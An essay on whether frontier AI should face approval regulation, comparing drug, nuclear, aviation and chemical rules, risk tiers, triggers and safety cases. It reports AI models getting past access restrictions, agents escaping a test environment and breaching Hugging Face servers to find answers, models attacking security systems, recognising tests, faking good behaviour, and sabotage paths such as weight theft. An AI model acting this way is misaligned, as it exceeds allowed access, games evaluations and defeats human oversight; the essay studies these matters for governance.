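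The Reactor Safety Study, led by the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen, gave the first comprehensive estimate of the risk of reactor accidents in 1975. His team listed events that could start an accident, traced how each safety system might then fail, and combined the probabilities. For example, if a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100, the two should happen together about once in 100,000 years, provided nothing causes both failures at once. Earlier that year, a single fire had disabled several safety systems at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama after a worker's candle ignited cables.

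The study put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, and its summary compared the danger to the public with that from meteorites. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group couldn't tell whether the estimate was too high or too low. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over licensing, withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it did not regard the overall risk estimate as reliable. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. About 70 American reactors had licences by then, although the commission had no overall risk estimate that it considered reliable.

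The commission adopted numerical safety goals only in 1986. One was that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident. The rules under which companies built today's American reactors set no numerical limit on meltdown risk, although Tegmark claimed in the debate that the law requires a company to demonstrate a risk below "one in 10,000 years" before it can start building. His figure comes from a benchmark for damage to the reactor core, which the commission accepted in 1990 to help its staff apply the safety goals. Companies do calculate this risk, as Tegmark said, and a licensing route introduced in 1989 requires them to. But the commission doesn't automatically refuse a license when the result is above the benchmark.

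It would also be strange to copy this benchmark for AI catastrophe. If each of about 95 American reactors had a one-in-10,000 chance of core damage every year, the country would expect about one such accident a century. That may be tolerable because a strong building surrounds the reactor, and the accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody directly. The same limit would be very lax for extinction. Ball gave the same figure, 0.01%, to show how little AI catastrophe worried him.

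### Aircraft

Ball pointed out in the debate that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks manufacturers to show that many separate parts have particular properties, for example that the metal in a turbine blade meets a technical standard. It doesn't ask them to prove that a plane will never crash, since nobody could. Suppliers also have to meet standards, including for how they manage risk internally. Tegmark replied that the government really wants a high-level result, such as the average number of flight hours between failures, and lets companies choose how to achieve it.

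Many aircraft rules require physical tests of parts, while others limit the probability of failure. A wing has to withstand one and a half times the greatest load engineers expect in service, and an engine casing has to contain a fan blade that breaks off at full speed. For systems such as flight controls, the manufacturer also has to show that any failure that would prevent a safe landing is "extremely improbable". In its guidance, the FAA interprets this as a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour.

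Regulators derived that number from accident records. Airliners had suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures had caused roughly a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Regulators then assumed, for convenience, that an aircraft has about 100 different system failures that could bring it down. Dividing one per ten million hours by 100 gives one per billion hours for each failure. A regulator could not derive a limit for AI catastrophe in this way, because there is no accident rate to start from.

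Engineers can't calculate a failure rate for software as they can for a pump, because software doesn't wear out. Aviation regulators instead require more careful development and testing where a software error would be more serious. This may be a better precedent for AI than the billion-hour figure. However, engineers can trace ordinary aircraft software line by line back to what it is supposed to do, which they can't do for a frontier model.

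The numerical targets also depend on judgment. A fault in a single sensor could cause a flight-control function on Boeing's 737 MAX to push the nose down. Boeing rated an unintended activation below the most serious category, partly because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct it, so the strictest requirements didn't apply. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The FAA had also let Boeing employees do much of its certification work. How well a requirement to demonstrate safety works therefore depends on how well the regulator can challenge the demonstration.

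### Chemicals

American chemical regulation puts the burden of proof on the government. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration lowered the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia, and the agency thought no level was known to be safe. The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in its 1980 Benzene decision. According to the leading opinion, the agency first had to show that exposure at the old limit more likely than not posed a significant risk.

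The opinion didn't require an exact probability, and it allowed cautious assumptions. It treated a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer as clearly insignificant, and suggested that a reasonable person might well find one in a thousand significant. The agency produced the missing risk estimates and adopted the same limit of 1 part per million in 1987. Regulation had to wait for a risk estimate, but not for everyone to agree on it. Researchers could calculate the estimate because they had records of workers who had died after breathing benzene. There are no such records for AI catastrophe, so the same requirement might block a rule indefinitely.

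The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 caused similar difficulties. It left about 62,000 existing chemicals on the market without a review. A company that wanted to make a new one had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency, but did not have to test it first and could usually start after 90 days if the agency did nothing. To order tests, the agency generally needed evidence that the chemical might be dangerous, which is hard to get without tests. The agency spent ten years preparing a ban on most asbestos products, but a court overturned most of the ban in 1991, partly because the agency hadn't shown that less burdensome measures would fail. Congress rewrote the law in 2016 so that the agency has to reach a decision on a new chemical before a company can make it, a change Congress had made for medicines in 1962.

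The European Union's REACH regulation, in force since 2007, follows the principle of "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a chemical a year has to register it and supply safety data, with more data for larger quantities. The company can usually start three weeks after it submits the data, without waiting for approval, unless the European Chemicals Agency objects. Authorities that want to restrict an ordinary chemical have to make the case for it, and companies need permission only for uses of certain very hazardous substances. For most chemicals, REACH therefore requires companies to produce evidence but not to persuade anyone that the evidence shows safety.

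| Rules | Who has to supply evidence | What it has to show | If the regulator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medicines, 1938–1962 | Company | Safety | Sale after 60 days |
| US medicines since 1962 | Company | Safety and effectiveness | No sale |
| US reactors | Company | Adequate protection, mainly through engineering rules | No construction |
| US aircraft | Manufacturer | Compliance with design rules and failure targets | No certificate |
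| US chemicals, 1976–2016 | Mostly the regulator | Unreasonable risk | Sale, after 90 days if new |
| EU chemicals since 2007 | Company | Basic properties and safe use | Sale after three weeks |

Legislators passed all of these laws without an agreed probability of disaster. But the drug laws followed deaths and injuries that nobody could dispute, and people already knew in 1976 that some chemicals were poisonous. Reactors are a better precedent for AI, because Congress required licences before any commercial reactor had operated. Even then, engineers understood how a reactor could overheat and release radiation, although they couldn't say how often it would. Ball objects that nobody has shown in concrete terms how AI would cause extinction.

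### Whether the conditions hold for AI

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines what makes approval work for drugs and whether the same conditions hold for frontier AI. It defines approval regulation as mandatory testing combined with a regulator's power to veto the next step. The veto gives companies a reason to test properly, and the regulator bases its decision on the results. Drug companies also have a lasting reason to behave well, because much of their future profit depends on drugs the regulator has yet to approve. Tegmark thinks similar rules would make AI companies invest more in safety. He guesses that the leading ones spend about 1% of their budgets on it.

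The regulator also needs to know what it is approving. A drug is a particular molecule, and doctors can combine results from thousands of patients who took it. An AI model changes when someone trains it further or connects it to other software, so it is unclear when it becomes a new product. An incident with one version may also be poor evidence about another. It can be unclear what counts as a medicine, too. Ball mentioned a company that sold genetically engineered mouth bacteria without consulting the FDA because, he said, the law classed them as probiotics.

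The greatest difference may be in what the tests can measure. Researchers have studied drug-induced liver damage for decades, so they know how to detect it and estimate how often it will happen. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can assign probabilities to AI's dangers, or even list them all. People who test AI models tend to look for problems they have already imagined. Financial regulators did the same before 2008, when their stress tests didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better during a test than afterwards.

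Kelsey didn't know the probability of birth defects either, but she made the right decision. She could tell the company what evidence was missing, such as longer toxicity studies, and the company knew how to do them. An AI regulator could refuse a model just as firmly but might be unable to tell the developer what evidence would be enough. That refusal would amount to a ban with no clear end, which is roughly what Ball fears. Tegmark accepts such a ban for superintelligence, but he would need better tests for the less dangerous systems he wants to approve quickly.

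Enforcement is the other major obstacle. US agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and nobody watches AI developers that closely. Even the FDA struggles to make companies finish the studies they promise. Five years after it approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such commitments. An unapproved drug is hard to sell widely because doctors and insurers will notice, but a developer could train a model in secret or in another country. Large training runs need so much computing power that data centres might be able to report them, but this would help less if capable models became cheap to build.

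An abandoned drug can also sit harmlessly on a shelf, but thieves could steal an unreleased AI model and use it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore raise the possibility of requiring approval before a large training run. That would protect against theft, but the regulator would have to decide without a model to test.

Many of these difficulties would affect other AI rules too. A court can't hold a developer liable for a model the court doesn't know exists, and a reporting law does little if companies conceal what they build. The lack of good tests is a problem more specific to prior approval, because the regulator has to judge each system in advance.

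Carpenter and Ezell don't conclude that approval is impossible for AI. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and in 1906 the federal government could act against most drugs only after they were on sale. They think lighter AI rules, such as registration and reporting, could help governments learn how to design stricter ones. They also note that European drug rules were once weaker than American ones but moved towards the stricter standard, contrary to the common fear that countries will compete to weaken their rules. They still think countries with less costly AI rules might well attract laboratories from abroad.

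This gradual approach resembles Ball's, and Carpenter and Ezell see a serious problem with it. The worst AI risks, if they materialise, may create conditions that are hard to escape, so they may call for stringent regulation from the start. Congress passed a drug law the year after the elixir killed 107 people, but nobody would be left to correct the rules after human extinction.

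## Sorting safe systems from dangerous ones

Tegmark thinks AI regulators could distinguish between products by risk, as drug regulators do when they treat a new opioid differently from a new vitamin. In the transcript of The Cognitive Revolution, he describes regulators who use "rough plausibility" to judge how much harm a product might do, put it in one of four classes, and demand much more evidence for the higher classes. American drug law doesn't have four such classes (medical devices have three, and controlled substances have five), but regulators do ask for more evidence for products that could do more harm.

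His example of a low-risk AI product is a program that translates English into Chinese or Japanese, since its worst mistake would probably just embarrass someone. A leading system for designing proteins or DNA would need much closer scrutiny. He would base the classes loosely on the safety levels that many AI companies have voluntarily adopted.

### A cheap screen first

The regulator would begin with a few questions that any developer can answer easily, such as what the system is for, how much computing power went into it, and whether it can act without supervision. A system that raises no concern could go on sale at once. The regulator would assign each of the others to a risk tier, and developers would have to supply more evidence for systems in higher tiers.

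Suppose developers submit 1,000 systems a year and the regulator has enough staff for 60 full reviews. If every system needed a full review, the backlog would grow by 940 a year. Now suppose that 10 of the systems are dangerous, and that a quick screen flags nine of them along with 5% of the safe ones. The regulator can review all of the flagged systems, about 59, and the other 941 go ahead immediately.

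One of those 941 is dangerous, and nobody will ask its developer for more evidence, however strict the top tier is. The regulator could use a more sensitive screen, but that would flag more safe systems and bring back the backlog. People with a high p(doom) will probably accept a longer queue than people with a low one.

Tegmark's promise that safe systems would move fast also holds only in comparison with a regime that reviewed every system in the same way. American developers don't generally need permission to release an AI model, so a screen couldn't get a translation program to its users any sooner than they get it now. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) gives a better reason to expect safe systems to have an advantage. Aguirre, who like Tegmark wants to stop the race to superintelligence, would make developers of the most dangerous systems pay for any harm, even if they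 weren't at fault, and exempt systems that are clearly weak, narrow or unable to act by themselves. Companies would then have a financial reason to build more of the safer kind, though a large enough profit from the dangerous kind might outweigh it.

### What should trigger stricter rules

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is probably the easiest trigger to check. Developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts, and people can agree on the total even if they disagree about the danger. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) describes compute as the common first measure for finding models that need closer oversight.

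But more compute doesn't always mean more danger. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of SB 1047, a Californian bill Ball opposed, which would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Around the time the governor vetoed it, in September 2024, OpenAI released o1 and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The small model almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold, yet it did better than many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Models of this type also improve when they have more computing time to answer a question, which the training total leaves out. And as computing gets cheaper, ordinary models will cross a fixed threshold and take up the regulator's time.

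Better methods also let developers achieve the same performance with less compute. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If this held for frontier models, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched in three years with about 6 × 10²⁴, which would fall below the threshold. He would let the regulator lower the limit over time. When a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, he would count the compute that went into both.

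Measured dangerous capabilities are closer to what people fear. A regulator could, for instance, apply its strictest rules to any model that gives substantial help with biological weapons. However, Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that experts disagree about how to measure such capabilities and which of them should cause alarm. Developers would also have a reason not to look for a capability if finding it brought them under regulation. A law could require them to run the tests, but it would then need some other trigger to determine which developers must do so. Raman and colleagues call capability an imperfect proxy for risk. A dangerous capability matters less if the model has strong safeguards or rival models can already do the same thing.

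Aguirre's tiers depend on three properties. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out long, complex tasks with little supervision, strong generality if it can do many things nobody specifically trained it to do, and strong intelligence if it matches human experts at what it does best. He thinks the most acute risks come from systems with all three, so the tier rises with the number of properties. He acknowledges two problems in footnotes. An expert virology model might be very dangerous even if it is narrow and can't act by itself, so he would move it up a tier. It may also be hard to build a very capable general system that nobody can easily make autonomous.

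Intended use is a reasonable trigger for regulating narrow products, such as a program that decides insurance claims. It works badly for a general-purpose model, because the same model might write poems for one person and help another attack a computer network, and the attacker won't declare that use. Rules based on use can also apply very broadly. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that under HB 1709, a Texas bill from 2025, an employer might have had to write an impact assessment just to advertise a job on social media.

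Ball and Ramakrishnan would prefer to regulate large developers, for example any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. Legislators can follow a company's spending more easily than technical progress, and small companies would be exempt. American regulators often approve drugs one product at a time but supervise banks as whole companies, because a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking. A spending threshold would miss a small company that stole a powerful model or found a cheap way to train one. It also would not separate a large company's harmless systems from its dangerous ones.

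In principle, the best trigger would be risk, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm. Raman and colleagues report that some researchers favour this, but warn that estimates for rare or new kinds of disaster may give a very broad range instead of a clear line. A risk trigger would therefore bring back the dispute about probability. Compute, spending and test results are cruder measures, but someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.01% and someone who puts it at 90% can usually read them the same way, though they would still argue about where to set the threshold.

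Regulators could combine triggers, using spending or compute to decide which developers have to test their models, and the test results to decide which tier each model belongs in. Narrow models in fields such as virology would need a separate rule, because they can be dangerous without being large or expensive.

### Four systems

Aguirre's scheme has five tiers, numbered 0 to 4, and is detailed enough to apply to actual products. Tier 0 has no requirements, and tier 1 may require a safety case before release, depending on the risk and the use. In tier 2, a developer must register before training the system and provide a safety case and independent audits before release. Tier 3 requires government approval of a safety plan before training and much stronger evidence before release. Tier 4 is for models that use more than 10²⁷ operations in training or 10²⁰ per second when running, and he would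 prohibit these until an international agreement lifts the limit.

| System | Strong autonomy | Strong generality | Matches experts | Aguirre's tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation tool | No | No | Perhaps | 0 or 1 |
| Protein-folding model | No | No | Yes | 1 |
| Driving system | Yes | No | Perhaps | 1 or 2 |
| General-purpose agent that does research and writes code | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3, or 4 if above the compute limit |

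The translation tool is easy to classify. If it translates as well as a professional, it moves up to tier 1, where a regulator could still allow it without further evidence. But many people now translate with a general-purpose model, and that model's tier would depend on everything else it can do.

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is nearly as easy. Aguirre says it took about a hundred-thousandth of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-4, and Tegmark praises it as a tool for discovering drugs. Some related models would need more care. Ball said in the debate that models trained on genetic sequences might help someone make a virus more dangerous, and Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers have used AI to create a synthetic virus. A model trained on genetic sequences could have the same three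 entries in the table as AlphaFold, so the regulator would also have to ask what it works on.

Tegmark expects autonomous vehicles to save more than a million lives a year. A driving system can also kill people, but its developer can collect good evidence about how safe it is by counting crashes over millions of miles. If it drives as well as an expert, it has two of Aguirre's properties and belongs in tier 2. That may be stricter than he intends, because elsewhere he treats self-driving cars as narrow systems that need no special liability beyond existing regulation. In either case, people can argue about how safe a car should be without discussing human extinction.

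The general-purpose agent is a much harder case. Aguirre says AI companies hope to capture a significant share of the world's $100 trillion annual output by automating human work, and they would need such agents to do it. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, has only one of his three properties, generality, so it belongs in tier 1. By 2026 the leading companies had general-purpose systems that could work alone for long periods on problems that challenge experts. These systems appear to belong in tier 3, or possibly tier 4.

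Tegmark predicted that only the race to superintelligence would slow noticeably. That could be true if regulators approved most general-purpose agents quickly, but Aguirre's rules would impose some of the longest delays on the companies' most valuable products. Aguirre replies that narrow tools and weaker general systems can provide almost everything people want from AI. He accepts that cures for diseases would take longer without the most advanced systems and calls this "a real cost". Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.01% will probably think that delay isn't justified, even if they accept how he would treat the other three systems.

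### Naming harms instead of defining superintelligence

Ball thinks any legal definition of superintelligence would ban useful systems, such as the mathematics-solving model he expects. He predicts that in practice a government would allow GPT-6 and then ban GPT-7 because it seemed too frightening. Researchers can't find out whether such a system is safe without building at least large parts of it, so the government would have to authorise some group to build it. That group would have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world, and Ball thinks this monopoly could also be dangerous.

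Tegmark answers that the law should name unacceptable outcomes, such as the overthrow of the government, without defining superintelligence. He compares a special ban on superintelligence to responding to thalidomide by banning medicines that cause babies to be born without arms or legs. That ban would not have covered a medicine that caused babies to be born without kidneys, so it made more sense to require companies to measure all side effects.

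Naming outcomes solves much of the drafting problem, because legislators can describe the overthrow of a government far more easily than they can define superintelligence. They still have to decide which systems the requirement covers. Tegmark would include any system that plausible experts think could cause such harm, and some experts would surely say this about a model that had solved mathematics and was speeding up AI research. The model's developer would then have to show that it won't cause the harm. If nobody knows how to show this, the law keeps the model off the market just as a ban would. Ball's objection therefore still applies, but it now concerns the available evidence rather than the definition.

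OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes something like a modest version of Ball's example, a general-purpose model that disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. When OpenAI let some staff use it, the model sometimes got around its access restrictions. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added safeguards and then restored limited use. No catastrophe followed, which supports Ball's view that a system can be brilliant at mathematics without threatening humanity. But the model needed better controls, and OpenAI could see this from its behaviour without deciding whether to call it superintelligent.

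### How a screen can miss danger

A system can become more dangerous after the regulator has assigned it to a tier, if the developer trains it further, gives it new tools or lets it spend longer on each task. Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe systems in which hundreds of small models work together, each below any likely compute threshold. Two models might be fairly harmless separately but dangerous together, for example if one has specialist knowledge and the other can carry out long plans. A regulator would therefore have to review major changes as well as new models. Developers could hardly update their products if it reviewed every change, but the tiers would soon be out of date if it reviewed too few.

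Tests can also miss behaviour that appears only in normal use. OpenAI's existing tests hadn't detected the problems with its mathematics model. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, while this one often kept trying until it found a way past. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and that developers should combine testing with limited, closely monitored use. This partly supports Ball's preference for learning from experience. However, only a small group at OpenAI was using the model, and the company could withdraw it at any time. A mistake during a worldwide release might be much harder to reverse.

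The worst case for a screen is a model that recognises a test and behaves better than usual. Raman and colleagues treat this as a risk that affects all the others, since it could undermine the tests for them. It also makes good results hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests in which the company gave its models very difficult tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and a newer model, Astra, in none. Astra may be better behaved, as OpenAI believes, but a model that had recognised the test could have got the same score.

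### When the burden should begin

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran the tests in an isolated environment, without some of the safeguards on its public products, to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI's preliminary account (2026) says the agents found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, but by then the agents had run their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

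A check at release could not have prevented this. One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so OpenAI would never have had to submit it. Another was GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have stopped the attack, so a regulator who examined the public version might reasonably have approved it. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during testing before release.

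The incident was far from a catastrophe and gives little indication of how likely one is, but it shows that a model can harm outsiders before anyone applies to release it. It also complicates any law that makes developers test for dangerous capabilities, because such a law would require experiments like this one. Developers should have to show that their test environments are secure before they run these experiments.

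Carpenter and Ezell also raised the possibility of starting the burden even earlier, before training. Aguirre favours this for the highest tiers, partly because a company that has spent a fortune on a system will be under great pressure to use it. But a regulator would have no finished model to test, and Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a model's capabilities are hardest to determine during training. The regulator could examine the developer's security, monitoring and plans for stopping, but could not judge whether the finished model would be safe.

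After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI placed some of these burdens on itself. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some of its training and a longer delay to its largest planned training run. The company now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. If its monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a small-scale burden of proof, since uncertainty counts against continuing.

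OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, and says the new security measures have greatly delayed its research. But these precautions also protect other companies from ordinary break-ins, so someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.01% could have good reason to support them. The same person would probably be much less willing to support a ban on training.

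### Acting on "cannot rule out"

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, had critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal. OpenAI hadn't established that Astra could do either, but it paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety framework required the company to slow development until the right safeguards were in place.

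Anthropic had done something similar in 2025, when it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had a dangerous capability. OpenAI also delayed a major model. According to Axios, this may be the first public case of a leading AI company doing so specifically because of cyber risks.

OpenAI compared one model's test results with a threshold it had written beforehand, and treated its own uncertainty as a reason for caution. This did not require anyone to agree on a p(doom). Ball, who considers extinction very unlikely, said in the debate that catastrophic cyberattacks are one of AI's foreseeable dangers. People who disagree widely about the likelihood of extinction could therefore support a rule of this kind.

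"Cannot rule out" would be a bad trigger if regulators took it literally, because nobody can completely rule out a dangerous capability in any advanced model. OpenAI had a more specific reason, since Astra's results had improved sharply in recent tests and experts had assessed them. A workable rule would require some evidence of this kind before shifting the burden to the developer, and regulators would have to decide how much is enough.

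The uncertainty about Astra lasted less than four weeks. The model got a perfect score on an existing test of its ability to exploit known flaws. OpenAI worried that it might have seen the material in training, so the company built another test from more recent flaws. It also had experts examine the model's performance against a well-protected browser and operating system. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra reached the critical level. It planned to release the model soon with new safeguards, and to limit the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers at first.

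In this case the suspicion was correct and the delay was short. We can't tell from one case how often such a rule would delay a harmless model, or how long the delay would last if the tests remained inconclusive. OpenAI also set the threshold, interpreted the results and decided that its safeguards were good enough, despite having a strong commercial interest in releasing the model. Tegmark wants people without such an interest to make that decision, and they might have taken much longer than four weeks.

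## What counts as a demonstration of safety

Tegmark's plan depends on whether developers can write a convincing safety case for a frontier model, and so far few have tried.

### Where safety cases come from

British regulators formally introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Other dangerous industries mostly relied on design rules. A series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s made people doubt those rules, because a company could follow all of them without asking whether its plant as a whole was safe. In 1988, for example, explosions on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. British regulations have required safety cases for offshore installations since 1992. Railways, chemical plants and the armed forces use them too.

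A safety case consists of a claim, a setting, an argument and evidence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches one for an imaginary AI model. The claim is that the model has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. In the setting, anyone with a free account can use the model, while an AI assistant watches for misuse and alerts staff. The argument is that the model isn't capable enough to cause such an event, and the evidence includes test results and experts' reasons for choosing those tests.

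A safety case needs an argument as well as test results. The developer has to explain why passing these tests means that the risk is acceptably low, and the model counts as unsafe until that explanation is convincing. The explanation can also become outdated. In the sketch, the developer allows for a year of improvements in the prompts and software that people use with the model, and has to write a new safety case once improvements exceed that allowance.

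Buhl and colleagues think safety cases may suit frontier AI better than fixed rules, because developers know more than regulators and the rules would soon be out of date. But safety cases are harder to assess consistently, because a regulator has to judge whether the argument is good, and that judgment depends partly on the regulator's prior.

Safety cases can also create false confidence. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the case had assumed from the start that a plane with such a long service record was safe. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

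### Affirmative safety

Under a proposal that Wasil and colleagues call affirmative safety, regulators would set a separate probability limit for each kind of harm, and a developer would have to show that it stays below every limit. In their illustrative table, the limit is 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock from automation and 1 in 100,000 for widespread loss of control.

Some of the evidence would come from the model's behaviour. For example, in a "sandwiching" experiment, a novice helps to train a model on a task, and an expert then checks the model's work. If the model has learned to tell the novice what the novice wants to hear, the training method doesn't prevent deception. Developers could also study a model's internal workings. Testers might train some models to disobey when nobody is paying attention, then ask the developers to pick them out from a set of models that otherwise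 behave identically. Wasil and colleagues also hope for mathematical proofs that a system will behave safely, but in 2024 they knew of few such proofs for frontier models, and research into how models work had not yet contributed much to arguments for safety. Regulators would also look at the company's security, safety culture and emergency plans.

Even with good evidence, a numerical limit is useful only if everyone knows what it measures. In *Taking control*, Miotti (2025) wants developers to show that the risk of extinction is acceptably low, and cites American nuclear regulation as a model. He writes that builders must show that a reactor has less than a 0.1% chance of increasing cancer risks for people living nearby. The actual safety goal is for a reactor to add no more than 0.1% to the cancer deaths that would occur anyway. If 2,000 people near a reactor die of cancer every year, the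 goal allows two more deaths a year. Under Miotti's reading, a reactor with a 0.05% chance of killing everyone nearby would be acceptable.

### Four kinds of argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) compares an AI system to someone who might steal a diamond. The diamond may be safe because that person is an infant who can't walk, is in jail, or doesn't steal. The owner may also rely on the head of a security company, who says the diamond is safe. Developers can argue in similar ways that an AI system is safe.

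An inability argument is an argument that the system could not cause a catastrophe even if its developer removed every restriction. Testing this by asking a model to build a biological weapon would be dangerous, so experts work out how people or the model itself might cause a catastrophe, then design harmless "proxy tasks" that require some of the same abilities. For instance, to find out whether a model could support itself on the internet, testers might check whether it can open an account on a site that pays for small online jobs. The developer then trains the model on human demonstrations of the tasks. If the model still fails, it probably lacks the ability, rather than hiding it or responding badly to a poor prompt.

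Clymer and colleagues want a margin of safety because the experts may miss a route to catastrophe, the training may fail to bring out an ability the model has, and users may find better ways to use the model after its release. A developer can show this margin by giving the model easier versions of the tasks, since a model that fails even those is probably far from dangerous.

The argument that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe weakens as models improve, because useful abilities overlap with dangerous ones. Clymer and colleagues expect that a system able to automate half of all cognitive work could probably also earn enough money online to keep copies of itself running. In early 2024 they thought models were "utterly incapable" of causing a catastrophe. By September 2026 OpenAI had concluded that Astra had critical cyber capabilities, so it could no longer argue that the model was unable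 to carry out a serious attack.

The developer can then make a control argument, which is that monitoring, isolation and other restrictions will prevent a catastrophe the system might otherwise cause.

In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the system will not cause a catastrophe even though it could. The developer has to test the system's behaviour in a very wide range of situations and show that the good behaviour will continue after release. But users will try things that the testers didn't, and a rare input that never came up in testing might trigger terrible behaviour. The model might also be faking good behaviour until it has a chance to do harm, in which case more tests of the same kind add little evidence. A developer could try to show that the model isn't faking, or find a way to read from its internal workings whether it believes its actions are harmless. Clymer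 and colleagues think either will probably require fundamental research advances.

AI systems may eventually become too complex for people to assess, and developers may have to defer to AI advisers that judge whether other systems are safe. The advisers would need to be at least as reliable as human experts, and someone would have to make a trustworthiness argument to show that they are honest. Deference therefore can't help a developer who has no way of telling whether a model is faking good behavior.

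The four kinds cover 16 more specific arguments. Clymer and colleagues rate each argument by how soon developers could use it, how much confidence it could provide and how well it would work for very powerful systems, and none gets the top rating on all three.

### Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report (2025), which assessed Claude Opus 4, was the first attempt by a frontier company to make such a case about a model's own intentions. Anthropic defined sabotage as harmful actions by the model itself that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report excluded harm that people deliberately cause with a model's help, such as a biological attack.

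Anthropic originally planned to make three largely separate arguments: that the model couldn't commit catastrophic sabotage, that it had no intention of doing so, and that staff would catch it if it tried. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, explains why this didn't work. Without monitoring, current models can already "do a lot of quite scary things". Bowman, who presented the report for Anthropic, is fairly sure that the models have no hidden plan, but he can't rule out that something in a single conversation might make a model act out of character. And no frontier company has all the monitoring it would need to be sure of catching sabotage.

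The team started by listing nine ways Opus 4 might set a catastrophe in motion, including tampering with safety research, planting hidden flaws in code to help a later model, stealing its own weights, and distorting decisions inside a major government. The team then defended a few dozen smaller claims and combined them to argue that each of the nine was unlikely.

One of these claims was that Opus 4 can't reliably hide what it is doing during complex tasks. In one test, the model had to complete a harmless main task and a harmful side task without a monitor noticing the side task. When it reasoned in writing before acting, it could never avoid mentioning the side task, which made it easy to catch. Anthropic admits that better prompting might have improved its performance, so the result may understate the model's ability to deceive.

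Anthropic concluded that the risk of sabotage was "very low, but not completely negligible". It was least able to rule out the model leaking company secrets to harm Anthropic, though it also considered this path the furthest from a catastrophe. METR (2025) reviewed the report with access to unredacted drafts, and a separate team inside Anthropic wrote its own critique. According to Bowman, both disagreed with some details but accepted the conclusion.

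Writing the safety case took about six months, required information from hundreds of people and produced about 60 pages. The team spent most of its time on practical questions, such as who would notice if the model did something strange and how quickly they would respond. It also found a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking and that mattered for two or three of the nine paths. Safety cases are worth writing even if outsiders don't trust them, because the company learns what it needs to fix.

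Bowman prefers the term "risk report" because a safety case in other industries often implies rigorous methods and decades of statistics on how often things fail. He doesn't think AI safety has reached that standard.

Timing is a problem if such a document is to be a condition of release. Opus 4 came out in May 2025, and Anthropic finished the report in late October. By then Anthropic had two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which the report's conclusions didn't cover and which had shown signs of recognising tests. A regulator who required the report first would have kept Opus 4 off the market for five months. Anthropic's own policy didn't require the report for Opus 4, so nobody knows what the company would have done if the conclusion had been worse.

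### What followed
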